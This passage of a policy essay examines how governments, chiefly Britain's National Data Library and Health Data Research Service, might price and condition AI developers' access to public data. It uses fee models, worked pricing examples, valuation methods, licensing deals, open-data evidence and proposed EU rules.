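# How states should price and condition private access to public data for model training

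## Public data, model training and the terms of access

Public data are data that public bodies collect or hold, whether they publish them or restrict access to them. Most are by-products of governing. Hospitals keep patient records, tax offices keep returns, weather services log temperatures, parliaments transcribe their debates, and national libraries scan their old books. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) want much of this material because AI models learn from examples, and some of these examples exist nowhere else.

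A state that gives these companies access to public data can do so for free, charge a fee, take a share of what a company later earns, or ask for something other than money. Britain is now working through this choice with two new institutions. The National Data Library is a programme to make public sector data easier to find and use, and the Health Data Research Service (HDRS) is a government-owned company set up as a single route to National Health Service (NHS) data for research. Jeni Tennison's policy brief for Cambridge's Bennett Institute, *The National Data Library and public benefit* (2025), considers what companies should give back. In a post about the brief, *What is a fair exchange for access to public data?* (2025), she groups public worries about commercial use under privacy, ethics and exploitation. Rules on who may see the data, and for what purpose, can address the worries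 about privacy and ethics. The terms of the exchange matter most for exploitation, the fear that companies, especially foreign ones, will profit from public data and return nothing.

### Three kinds of public data

Departments, agencies and local councils publish material such as guidance pages, statistics, maps and legislation for anyone to use. Developers can download and keep copies without negotiating, usually under the Open Government Licence, which permits reuse on light conditions. The National Data Library, which grew out of the data.gov.uk portal, is so far a directory of such data. It links to files on other bodies' sites and does not hold them, as Lanman and Panayotova explain in *The National Data Library* (2026). Their team checked links from 51,203 datasets in June 2026. When the library launched that month, it offered only non-personal, aggregated data, according to Global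 Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026).

How much AI models gain from open government data seems to depend on the data's format and on whether the same facts appear elsewhere. In *Methods to Assess the UK Government's Current Role as a Data Provider*, Majithia and Simperl (2024) made five small language models "unlearn" a set of UK government pages on welfare, then asked them 18 questions about benefits. Factual errors and omissions rose by 42.6% on average, while fluency barely changed. The models got worse mostly on subjects that few other websites cover, such as how Universal Credit interacts with Child Benefit. They got only slightly worse on mental health support for veterans, where news sites and forums repeat the official advice.

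By contrast, almost none of the 195 attempts to get the models to recall figures from five statistical datasets on data.gov.uk succeeded. Majithia and Simperl conclude that the portal was not a source for AI. That is slightly stronger than the test supports, because the two smaller model families also failed to recall the Bank of England's interest rate and may have been bad at recalling numbers in general. The models tested were also small and dated from 2024, whereas a current system can look up a statistic while answering. To do that it needs a working, readable file, and separate evidence suggests that public datasets may not always provide one. The Open Data Institute built a trial version of the library from more than 100,000 public datasets and found gaps in quality and accessibility, as Horton (2026) reported in *UK public data 'not yet usable' for AI*.

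Many personal records are administrative data, meaning records that public services create as they operate, such as tax, benefit, school or hospital files. The data controller, the legal term for the body that decides how and why to use the records, is often a single hospital or family doctor's practice, so national data can have many controllers. HDRS exists partly to give researchers a single point of access. According to the OECD's *UK Health Data Research Service (HDRS)* (2026), it will offer linked records from general practice, hospitals, prescribing, death registration, genomics and diagnostic imaging. In December 2026 HDRS announced, in *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026), a £7.2 million investment in eleven research projects that use NHS data.

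A developer who gains access to such records does not normally get a copy. The records are de-identified, with names and other direct identifiers removed or replaced, but a person's combination of diagnoses and dates can still identify them. The developer therefore works on the records inside a secure environment, a controlled computing system where approved users can run analyses but cannot take the data out. One body can hold both open and restricted data. A health service, for example, may publish the number of heart attacks in each county but restrict access to all the patient files behind those numbers.

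Archives, libraries and museums hold a third kind of public data, which consists of digital books, manuscripts, photographs and recordings. Copyright is often an obstacle to sharing this material, though privacy seldom is. An institution can own a book without owning the right to license its text, so it can freely offer only works that are out of copyright or were written by its own staff. Works must also be scanned before a model can be trained on them, and scanning costs money. Developers gain text or images that may never have been on the web. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) drew on books from the Library of Congress, and on volumes from before 1929 that the Internet Archive had scanned for university and research libraries. The British government plans to link Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer, to a new data facility that it calls a "British Library for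 the AI age", according to its progress update *National Data Library* (January 2026).

The Common Pile is also the best available evidence of how well a model can perform when trained only on free material. It holds eight terabytes of out-of-copyright or openly licensed text from 30 sources, including US federal documents, patents back to 1782 and House of Commons debates from 1918. Kandpal and colleagues trained two language models on it, and both performed about as well as Meta's Llama models of the same size from 2023, which were trained partly on unlicensed text. Today's leading systems perform far better. The comparison with KL3M, an earlier collection made up almost entirely of government documents, is more relevant to governments. Models trained on the Common Pile did substantially better than those trained on KL3M, which indicates that official text is useful for training a general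 model but inadequate on its own.

### Training, adapting and testing

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, contains many adjustable numbers called weights, which set how strongly each unit in the network acts on the next. To train the network, the developer feeds in an example and compares the output with the right answer, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, which is close to zero when that probability is near one and large when it is near zero. The unlearning that Majithia and Simperl used reverses this procedure, shifting the weights to increase the error on the chosen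 pages.

A developer can use a public dataset at three points, and the dataset's value differs at each. Pre-training builds a general model from scratch. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, it takes billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips. Any one public source is a small fraction of that data, and a developer who cannot get it will usually find a substitute.

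Adapting, or fine-tuning, means training a finished general model further on material from one field. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a large collection of radiological images. Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples than the initial training, but they have much more influence on what the product can do. A hospital system with a million well-labelled scans has fine-tuning data that a web crawl cannot replace.

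To test a model, the developer runs it on cases that were not in its training data and counts the errors, without changing the model's weights. Test data are valuable only while they stay unseen, because a model trained on the test questions will score well on them whatever its real ability. A state that publishes a good test set may therefore spoil it, which is a reason to keep some data closed even where privacy does not require it.

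The health model Delphi-2M is an example of training and testing on personal records. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They built it from scratch, using the design of an early language model with diagnoses in place of words. It represents each person's health history as a sequence of disease codes, with the age at which each first appeared, and predicts which diagnosis will come next and when. They trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, which is a research cohort of volunteers with linked health records, not an NHS dataset. They held back data from another 100,639 participants for checking, and ran a further test on diagnoses from a later period.

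The researchers then took the model's weights to Denmark and ran it, without retraining, on registry data for 1.93 million people. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random person who goes on to develop a disease above a random person who does not; 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The average AUC was 0.69 in the later British test and 0.67 in the Danish one, so most of what the model had learned from British volunteers also applied to Danes.

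### Why the model can leave and the data stay

The Danish test was possible because a trained model is separate from its training data. Delphi-2M has 2.2 million weights, which at four bytes each make a file of about nine megabytes. Anyone who has that file can make predictions without any British patient records. The same is true of far larger models. A secure environment can therefore keep every record inside, as intended, while most of the commercial value leaves in the trained model.

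The separation is not complete. Models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data, which Majithia and Simperl's recall tests were designed to detect, and with health records this would be a breach of confidence. Models also reproduce quirks of record-keeping. Delphi-2M predicts a septicaemia rate eight times as high for people who have any other hospital record as for people who have none. This is partly because hospitals make nearly all septicaemia diagnoses, so people whose hospital records are missing look healthier than they are.

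Setting terms is difficult for a state because the value of its data can pass from one model to another. Shmatko and colleagues used the model Delphi-2M to generate artificial health histories, then trained a second model only on those. They report that its average AUC was 0.74, only three points below the original's. Developers of language models do something similar in distillation, where they train a small "student" model on the outputs of a large one. An agreement that requires payment for "use of the data" would arguably miss both cases. To cover them, it would have to name the model and any models derived from it. The state has the most leverage before training starts and when the developer asks permission to remove the weights from the environment where the model was trained. If the company then publishes the weights for anyone to download, they can't be recalled.

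### The terms a state can set

Under open release, the state publishes the data and lets anyone use them without charge. A fee is a payment for access that does not depend on what the company later earns. A royalty is a share of the revenue from a product that the company made with the data. A levy is a compulsory charge on a class of firms, whether or not anyone can trace their products to particular data. With equity, the state takes shares in the company and gains if their value rises. A service in kind is payment in work or products, such as free software for the hospital that supplied the records, a discount for the public sector, or computing time for university researchers. A non-financial condition is a duty that the company accepts in return for access, such as returning the data it has cleaned or selling the resulting product at an affordable price.

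One agreement can combine several of these. Tennison considers nearly all of them, and adds general taxation, which can pay for data infrastructure but gives the public no visible link between a company's access and what it returns. To compare them she proposes five goals for any such scheme:

1. Encourage use of public data, which includes being easy for organisations to understand and administer.
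2. Give the public sector a return that offsets at least some of the cost of the infrastructure, while keeping administrative costs low.
3. Promote equitable innovation and growth in the UK, which might mean favouring smaller, home-grown businesses.
4. Create social value, particularly towards the government's wider aims, such as net zero emissions.
5. Build public trust, with terms that are easy to explain, that feel fair, and that do not tempt officials to relax the safeguards.

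Tennison does not rank them, and does not list the safety of the resulting model, which would have to be considered under social value or trust.

A flat fee shows how these goals can conflict. Suppose a health data service costs £1 million a year to run and twenty companies want access. A fee of £50,000 each covers the cost, which satisfies the second goal. A large drug company can easily afford that, but for a start-up with five staff it may equal an employee's salary. If ten start-ups drop out, the remaining ten companies must pay £100,000 each to cover the cost, and the service then reaches only firms that were already rich, contrary to the third goal. Cutting the fee to £10,000 could bring the start-ups back, but taxpayers would have to cover the remaining £800,000. A lower rate for small firms would reduce the conflict, provided that "small firm" can be defined in a way that excludes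 subsidiaries of large ones.

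## What sets the price: cost, value and bargaining power

The start-ups in that example drop out because a flat fee divides a fixed cost equally among firms that benefit very unequally from access. Most goods have some fixed cost, but nearly all the cost of data comes before the first user arrives, which makes data unusually hard to price.

### Costly to assemble, cheap to share

*Realising the value of health care data* (2019), a paper by the accountancy and consulting firm EY, reports that NHS family doctors held about 55 million patient records and hospitals about 23 million, in separate systems and mixed formats, with some older files still on paper. To make one research dataset, the NHS would have to digitise, clean and link these records, then host and protect the result. That work costs the same whether one company uses the dataset or a hundred do. Each further user adds only the cost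 of vetting an application, setting up a workspace and checking what the user takes out.

Economists call data non-rival because one person's use of it, such as a company training a model on hospital records, leaves just as much for everyone else. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) notes that wide use can spoil some data, as when test questions leak into training sets. In most cases, though, a state saves almost nothing by refusing a company access.

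Non-rivalry can also be a reason to charge. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which assesses options for copyright reform, lists it among the market failures that affect creative work, because anyone can copy what is online and authors may then earn too little to write more. This argument is weak for administrative data, because hospitals would record diagnoses even if no company paid for them. It is stronger for cleaning and linking the records. Fees might therefore reasonably cover the fixed cost of making them usable, but not the cost of creating the records, which taxpayers have already paid.

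A marginal-cost price covers only the extra cost of serving one more user. No firm is priced out if its gain from the data exceeds that cost, so this price produces the most worthwhile use. But it contributes nothing to the fixed cost, whereas fees under cost recovery together cover both.

### A worked example

A hypothetical health data service costs £6 million a year to run before anyone uses it, plus £50,000 for each user. Four large drug companies value access at £3 million a year each, and forty small firms value it at £150,000 each.

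At a price of £50,000, all 44 firms join. Access is worth £18 million to them in total, and the service costs £8.2 million (a fixed £6 million plus £50,000 for each firm). The net benefit to the firms and the state together is £9.8 million. But the fees bring in only £2.2 million, so the state loses the £6 million fixed cost.

Suppose the finance ministry insists on recovering costs through a single price. Dividing £8.2 million by 44 gives about £186,000, which is more than access is worth to a small firm, so all forty small firms leave. The four large firms stay, but they must now cover £6.2 million between them, or £1.55 million each. The net benefit falls by £4 million to £5.8 million, because each of the forty small firms valued access at £100,000 more than the cost of serving it.

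Charging two prices avoids this loss. If the 40 small firms pay £100,000 each and the four large ones pay £1.05 million each, the fees total £8.2 million, which is exactly the cost of serving all 44.

| Price | Firms that join | State's balance | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50,000 for everyone | 44 | –£6m | £9.8m |
| £1.55m for everyone | 4 | £0 | £5.8m |
| £100,000 (small), £1.05m (large) | 44 | £0 | £9.8m |

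The large firms also prefer two prices to one, because each pays £500,000 less once the small firms contribute. Many other pairs of prices would give the same net benefit of £9.8 million. As the small firms' fee rises from £50,000 to £150,000, the large firms' fee can fall from £1.55 million to £550,000. Because these pairs are equally efficient, who should pay the fixed cost is a political choice.

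It is also not obviously wrong for taxpayers to bear the £6 million. Taxes discourage some work and investment, so raising a pound costs the economy more than a pound. Even so, the subsidised price of £50,000 is better than the single break-even price unless that extra cost exceeds 67p for every pound raised (£4 million divided by £6 million), which is a high threshold. The worst option for users is the single price that raises the most money, £3 million. Only the four large firms would pay it, and they would gain nothing.

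The two-price result depends mainly on the state being able to tell large firms from small ones and knowing what access is worth to each. If one large company buys access through a small subsidiary, the state loses £950,000. If access is worth £1 million to each large firm, not £3 million, all four will refuse to pay a fee of £1.05 million, and the state will collect £4 million against costs of £8 million. Firms know their own valuations much better than officials do, and have a strong incentive to understate them.

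The example also assumes that no firm loses when a rival gains access. In practice, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note, a dataset's value to each buyer falls as access spreads. The example leaves out any harm to patients' privacy and any health gain that the firms' profits do not reflect. It also counts profit as a benefit wherever the owner lives. With the two prices above, the large firms keep £7.8 million of the £9.8 million. If all four are foreign, most of the gain goes abroad, which is the fear of exploitation that Tennison describes. This loss of the gain to other countries is also the main economic argument for charging such firms more than cost recovery requires.

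### The most a developer would pay

A developer's reservation price is the most it would pay for access. It equals V − b, where V is the value of the developer's project with the public data and b is the value of the same project with the next best source, after paying for that source.

Suppose a developer expects a scan-reading model trained on NHS scans to make it £10 million before it pays for the scans. If it bought scans from an American hospital chain instead, it would make £8 million after paying for them. The most it will pay for the NHS scans, its reservation price, is therefore £2 million. At £3 million it would do better with the American scans, though a minister who hears that the product is worth £10 million may well feel cheated by an offer of £2 million. An access condition that costs the developer £500,000 to meet lowers its reservation price to £1.5 million.

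The state, for its part, should not accept less than the cost of serving the user, c. Any price between c and V − b leaves both sides better off than no deal. The outcome can be written as

price = c + s × (V − b − c)

where s, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the joint gain that the state wins. If c is £50,000 and the two sides split the gain evenly, the price is £1.025 million.

Health bodies probably have little bargaining power. Bradley, Hemphill and colleagues (2022) observe in *Healthcare systems must get fair value for their data* that many lack specialists in commercial and intellectual property law, and that agreements with technology companies often stay private. Secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge a deal, and it presumably also hurts the next hospital to negotiate, because it has no earlier price to cite. There are also few buyers, and the UK government warns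 that a market with a small number of large AI developers weakens sellers' bargaining position.

The state can also influence b. If each hospital bargains alone, a developer's next best source for one hospital's scans may be the hospital in the next town, and the two will undercut each other. A single seller such as HDRS removes that alternative. Bradley and colleagues want health bodies to use central negotiating expertise, and suggest that governments might require it. The state has less control over the other substitutes, which are web data, foreign records and synthetic data.

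For material already on the web, b is often close to V. Majithia and Simperl found only small losses on welfare subjects that other websites also cover, and those losses are in effect a measure of V − b. Fagan (2026) also analyses licensing by asking when losing content would harm a model. The law affects b too, since a developer that can scrape content for free has little reason to license it. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, attributes the slow growth of the training data market to unsettled copyright law, because nobody wants to build a payment system for something a court may soon declare free. The US Department of Justice has argued in the New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft that training on publishers' content is fair use. If the court agreed, b would rise for every publisher's archive, and if it disagreed, b would fall.

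**Foreign health records.** EY expected the NHS to have an advantage only until other countries put patient records of similar depth and scale on the market. Since Delphi-2M worked nearly as well on Danes as on Britons, a developer could perhaps train on Danish registers and sell the product in Britain. A British hospital would still want the product tested on British patients, and Danish records are little help for that. The NHS may therefore have more bargaining power over test data than over training data.

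**Synthetic data.** Artificial records, like the health histories that Delphi-2M generated, can stand in for real ones in training. A state's first customer could therefore create a substitute for the dataset and, unless the agreement forbids it, sell or give that substitute to the second customer. But *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) argues that synthetic data can rarely replace real data in health care. Generating good synthetic data usually requires real records, and models trained repeatedly on the output of other models can deteriorate. Rare diseases are especially difficult because there are few real cases to train the generator on.

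### Four ways to value a dataset

Neither side can observe V or b directly, so both rely on valuation methods. The four common methods measure different things and can give very different figures for the same data.

Replacement cost is what a buyer would have to spend to assemble an equivalent dataset. It puts a ceiling on the price, because no developer will pay £5 million for something it can recreate for £3 million. There is now a large market in data made to order. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give the example of Mercor, which connects AI companies with experts who write training material and has annual revenue of about $450 million. The method fails when nobody can recreate the data. Thirty years of a patient's medical history, for example, take thirty years to collect. The method can also undervalue useful data. EY notes that on a cost basis, data that an organisation captures automatically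 in its normal business look less valuable than data that people collect specially. Most administrative data are captured automatically.

Market comparison values a dataset the way houses are valued, by finding similar ones that have sold and adjusting for the differences. Data are harder to compare than houses because few sales are public and each contract has its own limits on use. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also describe a "verification paradox", in which buyers must examine a dataset to judge its quality but can often copy it once they have access. Public bodies can partly solve this with a secure environment, where a developer can test the data before agreeing a price but can't take a copy.

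The expected-income method estimates what the data will earn or save in future. It tends to measure V but leave out b, and it may credit the data with value that comes from the developer's engineers and computers. Much official British work is of this general type, but it is meant to justify spending on data rather than to set a price. An initial UK government estimate covers the value of public sector data to the whole economy. The UK government's *Measuring the economic, social and environmental value of public sector location data* offers public bodies a seven-step method for making an investment case. HM Treasury's *April 2026 Balance Sheet Framework update* (2026) includes a Data Valuation Framework, which the blogger Boswarva criticises for giving public bodies permission to seek commercial income from their data. The risk is real, since a large estimate of social value can easily become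 a revenue target.

The fourth method measures how much the data improve a model's performance. The developer trains one model with the data and another without them, then compares the results. Jia and colleagues propose a version that needs less computation, in which the developer trains small models on samples of the data and extrapolates to the full size. Developers could then base their bids for access on the predicted improvement. Of the four methods, this comes closest to measuring V − b, provided the comparison model is trained on the next best data and not merely on less data. Someone must still convert the gain in accuracy into money, and a two-point improvement might be worth a great deal in cancer screening and nothing in appointment booking.

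The method also shows diminishing returns. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that performance improves as a power of dataset size, with exponents usually between 0.3 and 0.5. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling the data cuts a model's avoidable error by about 19%. Cutting the remaining error by another 19% requires doubling the data again, to four times the original amount. A developer that already has ten million scans will therefore pay much less for another million than a newcomer would.

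When several datasets improve a model together, the gain has to be divided among them. The usual method is the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages how much a dataset adds across every order in which the datasets could be combined. Suppose British scans alone raise a model's accuracy by 10 points, American scans alone by 8, and both together by 12. The British scans add 10 points if they are used first and 4 if they are used second, so their Shapley value is 7. The American scans add 8 or 2, so their value is 5, and the two values sum to the full 12 points.

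But a developer that already has the American scans gains only 4 points from the British ones, and will not pay for 7 points. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing money fairly, and Jia and colleagues use it to share a payment among the people or bodies that supplied the data. HDRS could use it to split a fee among hospitals, though an exact calculation for 20 hospitals would cover more than a million combinations of datasets. Researchers have developed shortcuts that estimate the values during a single training run.

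### EY's valuation of NHS data

The best-known figures for the value of NHS data come from EY's 2019 paper, which used both market comparison and expected income. EY put the market value of the 55 million records to a commercial organisation at "several billion pounds". Separately, it estimated that a cleaned and linked dataset could yield benefits of £9.6 billion a year.

| Source of benefit | NHS savings per year | Benefit to patients per year | Starts |
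|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of large datasets | £2.7bn | no estimate | year 1 |
| AI | £1.7bn | £2.5bn | year 3 |
| Personalised medicine | £0.6bn | £2.1bn | year 10 |
| Total | £5.0bn | £4.6bn | |

Of the £9.6 billion, £5 billion is money the NHS would save by working more efficiently, such as by copying the best hospitals' practices and wasting fewer drugs on patients who do not respond to them. The other £4.6 billion is the value of better health. Neither sum includes income from companies, and the NHS could in principle make most of the savings without selling anything. EY suggests that selling access could produce "a compelling revenue stream", but puts no annual figure on it.

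EY's summary values the dataset at "as much as £5bn per annum", which is easy to mistake for a price. Bradley and colleagues, writing in the BMJ, gave £5 billion as the indicative market value of NHS data "if it were to be sold for commercial purposes". In EY's paper, £5 billion is the annual saving, and the market value is only "several billion". The difference matters to a finance ministry estimating its income from licences.

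The market value is the weaker of the two estimates. EY took companies that hold patient records, divided each company's total value by its number of records, and used the results as a guide to what an NHS record is worth. Cerner, for example, was worth £13.3 billion and held 100 million records, which gives £133 a record. But Cerner's main business was selling software to hospitals, and its value reflected its products, staff and contracts. Among the companies that hold general patient records, the figures ranged from £3 to £4,990 a record, and EY's typical range was £21 to £192. Multiplying that typical range by 55 million records gives £1.2 billion to £10.6 billion. EY also values the genetic data of one company, Foundation Medicine, inconsistently, at about $6,000 a record in its main text and £20,905 in its appendix.

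EY acknowledges many of these problems. It warns that the company values include much besides data and that its benchmarks refer to clean data in active use, which NHS records were not. It also lists diminishing returns as a factor, although its estimate multiplies by the number of records, which gives the last million the same value as the first. Most importantly, EY expected cleaning, linking and protecting the records to be expensive but left estimating the cost for later work, so £9.6 billion is a gross figure, before these unknown costs are deducted.

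EY also stood to gain work if ministers believed its figures, though that doesn't make the figures wrong. Its paper advises the NHS and the government to find partners with the expertise to get value from the data, and closes with contact details for EY's health care valuation team and a description of its services.

### What AI developers have paid

Reported deals for training data are a poor check on such estimates. Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly reported deals dated from 2016 to 2025, but only 16 had a disclosed amount, totaling $677.3 million. That total is imprecise because it adds a five-year sum, the $250 million OpenAI agreed to pay the publisher News Corp, to an annual one, the $60 million Google pays the discussion site Reddit. The News Corp deal makes up 37% of the total, and the median disclosed amount is $25 million. Four of the 73 entries are disputes in litigation,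 and two are agreements between NHS hospitals and the AI company DeepMind, neither with a price.

Other counts differ widely. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mapped 78 deals. *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), a running list kept by the newsletter Media and the Machine, had reached 91 by June 2026, and The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) put the total at 99 in September. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) puts the number of content licences at about 280 as of April. All of these may be far too low. A former Meta dealmaker told Media and the Machine that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for each public one. That is one person's guess, but recent news also suggests that some deals stay private. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that Meta's licence with the magazine publisher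 became public in November 2026 because a former chief executive mentioned it. In the same month, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reported an agreement with the Associated Press, but a data supplier quoted by Media and the Machine in June believed that Anthropic had already been paying privately for other content.

The prices that are public mostly fit the theory. Stock images are plentiful, and Freepik licensed about 200 million of them for roughly $6 million, or 3 cents each. Books are harder to replace, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas record $5,000 a title for HarperCollins, split equally with the author. News Corp's contracts are an example of non-rivalry. Two years after its deal with OpenAI, it licensed its content to Meta as well, for up to $50 million a year according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*. OpenAI was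 paying about the same annual rate, and supplying the material a second time cost News Corp very little. TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal* reports that the two companies confirmed the contract but not its terms. The $50 million figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns.

These prices are an unreliable guide for a public body. News publishers account for 48 of the 91 deals on the June list, and they increasingly sell live access to fresh articles for use in chatbot answers. Media and the Machine counted 2 such deals in 2023 and 18 in 2025. A hospital archive has nothing equivalent to sell. The UK government also points out that most reported deals are between large developers and large rights holders, so they are little help in estimating what a council or a county record office could charge.

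Company accounts are better evidence than leaked prices. The academic publisher Wiley, whose journals are among the hardest texts to replace, earned $49 million from AI in its 2026 financial year, or 3% of its revenue, according to Research Information's *Wiley research business grows as publisher hails ‘breakout year’*.

There is almost no evidence on the price of health data. The only disclosed price in either academic list is for Tempus, an American company that sells access to de-identified clinical and genetic records. Jia and colleagues put it at $72.8 million, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas at $200 million over three years, or about $67 million a year. A licence on that scale would pay for a lot of data cleaning, but it is only around a hundredth of the £5 billion a year that EY expected the NHS to save through its own use of the data.

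## Open access, and charging only the largest firms

News Corp and Tempus can charge for their data because they can refuse to supply it. A public body that publishes a dataset under an open licence gives up that power. It cannot charge a company that has lawfully downloaded the file, or require the company to test the model it trains. Governments already release most of their published data on these terms. A state therefore has to decide whether the benefits of free release justify the lost income and leverage, and whether to make an exception for a few very large firms.

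### What an open licence gives away

An open licence is a permission that the owner of copyright or database rights grants to everyone in advance. The Open Government Licence, which Britain's National Archives maintains, lets anyone, anywhere, copy, adapt and sell public sector information without paying. Users must credit the source and must not imply that the government endorses their product. The licence does not cover personal data or anything to which someone else owns the rights.

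The permission is also perpetual. A department can put stricter terms on next year's edition of a dataset, but anyone who holds this year's can keep using it and pass it on. This matters more for training than for most other uses, because a developer needs a collection of text only until the model is trained, while a satnav company, for example, needs a new road map every year.

The US federal government has even less to bargain with. American copyright law does not protect works that federal officials produce as part of their jobs, so agencies have no copyright licence to attach terms to. The Common Pile could therefore include federal documents without permission. A separate statute stops agencies from charging more than the cost of dissemination unless Congress has authorised it. The copyright rule doesn't extend to the fifty states, and federal agencies can still set terms by contract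 for unpublished data.

British law is similar on price. Regulations from 2015 limit most public bodies to charging the marginal cost of reuse, with exceptions for libraries, museums, archives and bodies that must earn part of their income. A minister who wanted Google to pay more than a start-up for an ordinary published dataset would probably have to change those regulations as well as the licence.

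The National Data Library has little to charge for at present, because developers can bypass its links and download the same files from the bodies that publish them. Charging would make sense only if the library offered more, such as restricted records or a dependable supply of cleaned files. (The government plans a separate marketplace for digitised culture, the Creative Content Exchange.) The gaps in quality that the Open Data Institute found are arguably a bigger problem than the missing income. They hurt small firms most, because a start-up may give up on a badly formatted spreadsheet that a large developer can pay engineers to repair.

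### What free release has achieved

Some of the best evidence that cheap public data create wealth comes from gold exploration. Landsat, a series of American government satellites, began photographing the Earth's surface in 1972, and geologists can use the images to find faults and rock formations near which gold tends to lie. Clouds and technical failures delayed the first usable images of some regions by years, and these delays had little to do with how much gold was in the ground. In a 2022 study, the economist Abhishek Nagaraj used the differences in timing to compare gold discoveries in regions that had a clear image with discoveries in regions that did not yet have one. The images nearly doubled the rate of significant discoveries. Small exploration companies increased their share of discoveries from about 10% to 25%.

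Together, those two results imply that small companies gained far more in proportion, but large companies made more additional discoveries. For every 100 discoveries without the images, there would be nearly 200 with them. Small companies' discoveries would rise from 10 to almost 50, and large companies' from 90 to almost 150.

In those years the government sold copies of the images for a modest fee and put no limits on reuse, so the study is, strictly, evidence for marginal-cost pricing rather than free access. In the 1980s Congress handed sales to a private company, and the price of a single scene rose to more than $4,000. The government later took sales back and charged about $600 a scene. In 2008 it opened the whole archive to free download, and distribution rose from dozens of scenes a day to thousands.

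That jump exaggerates the benefit, since many of the new users presumably valued a scene at less than $600. Nagaraj and two colleagues instead studied about 24,000 scientific publications based on Landsat images. As the price fell and the restrictions on sharing eased, the quantity and quality of this research rose. Researchers in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions benefited disproportionately, and they tended to study neglected regions near their homes.

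In a 2013 paper, Heidi Williams studied the opposite case, in which a company restricted data that might have been free. Around 2000, the company Celera and the publicly funded Human Genome Project were both sequencing human genes. The public project released its sequences to everyone. Celera let academics see its data if they agreed not to redistribute it, and required companies to negotiate a licence for commercial use. These restrictions lasted two years at most, because the public project sequenced the same genes again and released the results. Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were public from the start. She found that the restrictions reduced later research and product development, including diagnostic tests, by 20% to 30%, and that the gap did not close when the restrictions ended.

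Later work by Williams and Bhaven Sampat suggests that this finding does not apply to property rights in general. They studied patents on human genes and found no measurable effect, on average, on follow-on research. Patenting a gene makes its sequence public, whereas Celera's contracts controlled access to the sequence. The comparison is consistent with the damage coming from having to negotiate before seeing or sharing the data, though it does not prove this.

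For model training, the closest parallel to Landsat is ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that anyone can download free. It is published by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body. Google DeepMind trained its forecasting model GraphCast on 39 years of ERA5 data, and in 2023 the company reported that GraphCast beat the Centre's leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. Huawei and Nvidia also trained weather models on ERA5. The companies published their methods, which benefited the Centre even though it had not asked for anything in return. In 2025 it began running its own AI forecasting model.

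ERA5 has no close substitute, and neither did a satellite image of a remote desert in 1975. Free release matters much less when the same facts are widely available online, as with most of the welfare guidance that Majithia and Simperl tested. The Celera result applies best to specialised data that many small teams might use in ways nobody can predict. It applies less well to general language models, which would hardly change if one source required a contract. None of these studies covers privacy risks, so they don't justify publishing patient records.

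### Does openness favour the biggest firms?

Open data is available to Google, Huawei and Nvidia as well as to the users most people have in mind when they defend it. Open Future, a European think tank that supports open access, argues in *Openness, Power, and the Paradox of Open Data in the Digital Omnibus* (2025) that rules that treat every user alike can give most of the benefit to those with the capital and infrastructure to exploit data on an industrial scale. It calls this the "Paradox of Open", and adds that demand from AI developers is raising the running costs of the institutions that supply the data.

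The gold study partly answers the objection, because small companies gained share there. But those companies needed only a geologist to read a Landsat image and enough money to drill, whereas free text is of little use to a firm that cannot afford the chips to pre-train a leading language model. Specialised models can need much less computing power. GraphCast took about four weeks to train on 32 chips, which a university or a well-funded start-up could rent. The objection is therefore strong for general pre-training and much weaker for fine-tuning and for scientific models, where skilled staff may be scarcer than computing power.

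Charging only the largest firms could raise money for the public bodies that maintain the data. It could also narrow the cost gap between those firms and smaller competitors, but for most datasets the fee would be trivial compared with the cost of computing, and it would not give small firms any more chips. Fairness and the need to pay for upkeep are therefore stronger reasons to charge than competition is.

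### Europe's two proposed exceptions

The European Commission gave competition as its reason when it proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. The package would simplify several EU digital laws and move the 2019 Open Data Directive into the Data Act. Under the directive, reuse of public sector documents is free, although a public body may recover the marginal cost of supplying them, including anonymising them. Libraries, museums, archives and bodies that must earn income can charge more.

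COMMUNIA's *The Digital Omnibus and open data* quotes two new articles that would allow different treatment of "very large enterprises". Article 32q(6) would let public bodies charge these firms more, and the charge could include the cost of collecting, producing and storing the data, "together with a reasonable return on investment". Article 32r(4) would let public bodies set "special conditions" for the same firms. Both the charges and the conditions must be proportionate and based on objective criteria, such as a firm's economic power or its ability to acquire data. One criterion is whether the EU has designated the firm a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for dominant online platforms.

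Suppose a court service spends €10 million a year collecting, producing and storing its judgments, and €10,000 supplying them to each bulk user. Today it could charge each user at most €10,000. Under Article 32q(6) it could also charge very large firms for the €10 million, plus a return of, say, 5%. If five such firms split that amount equally, each would pay €2.1 million on top of the €10,000.

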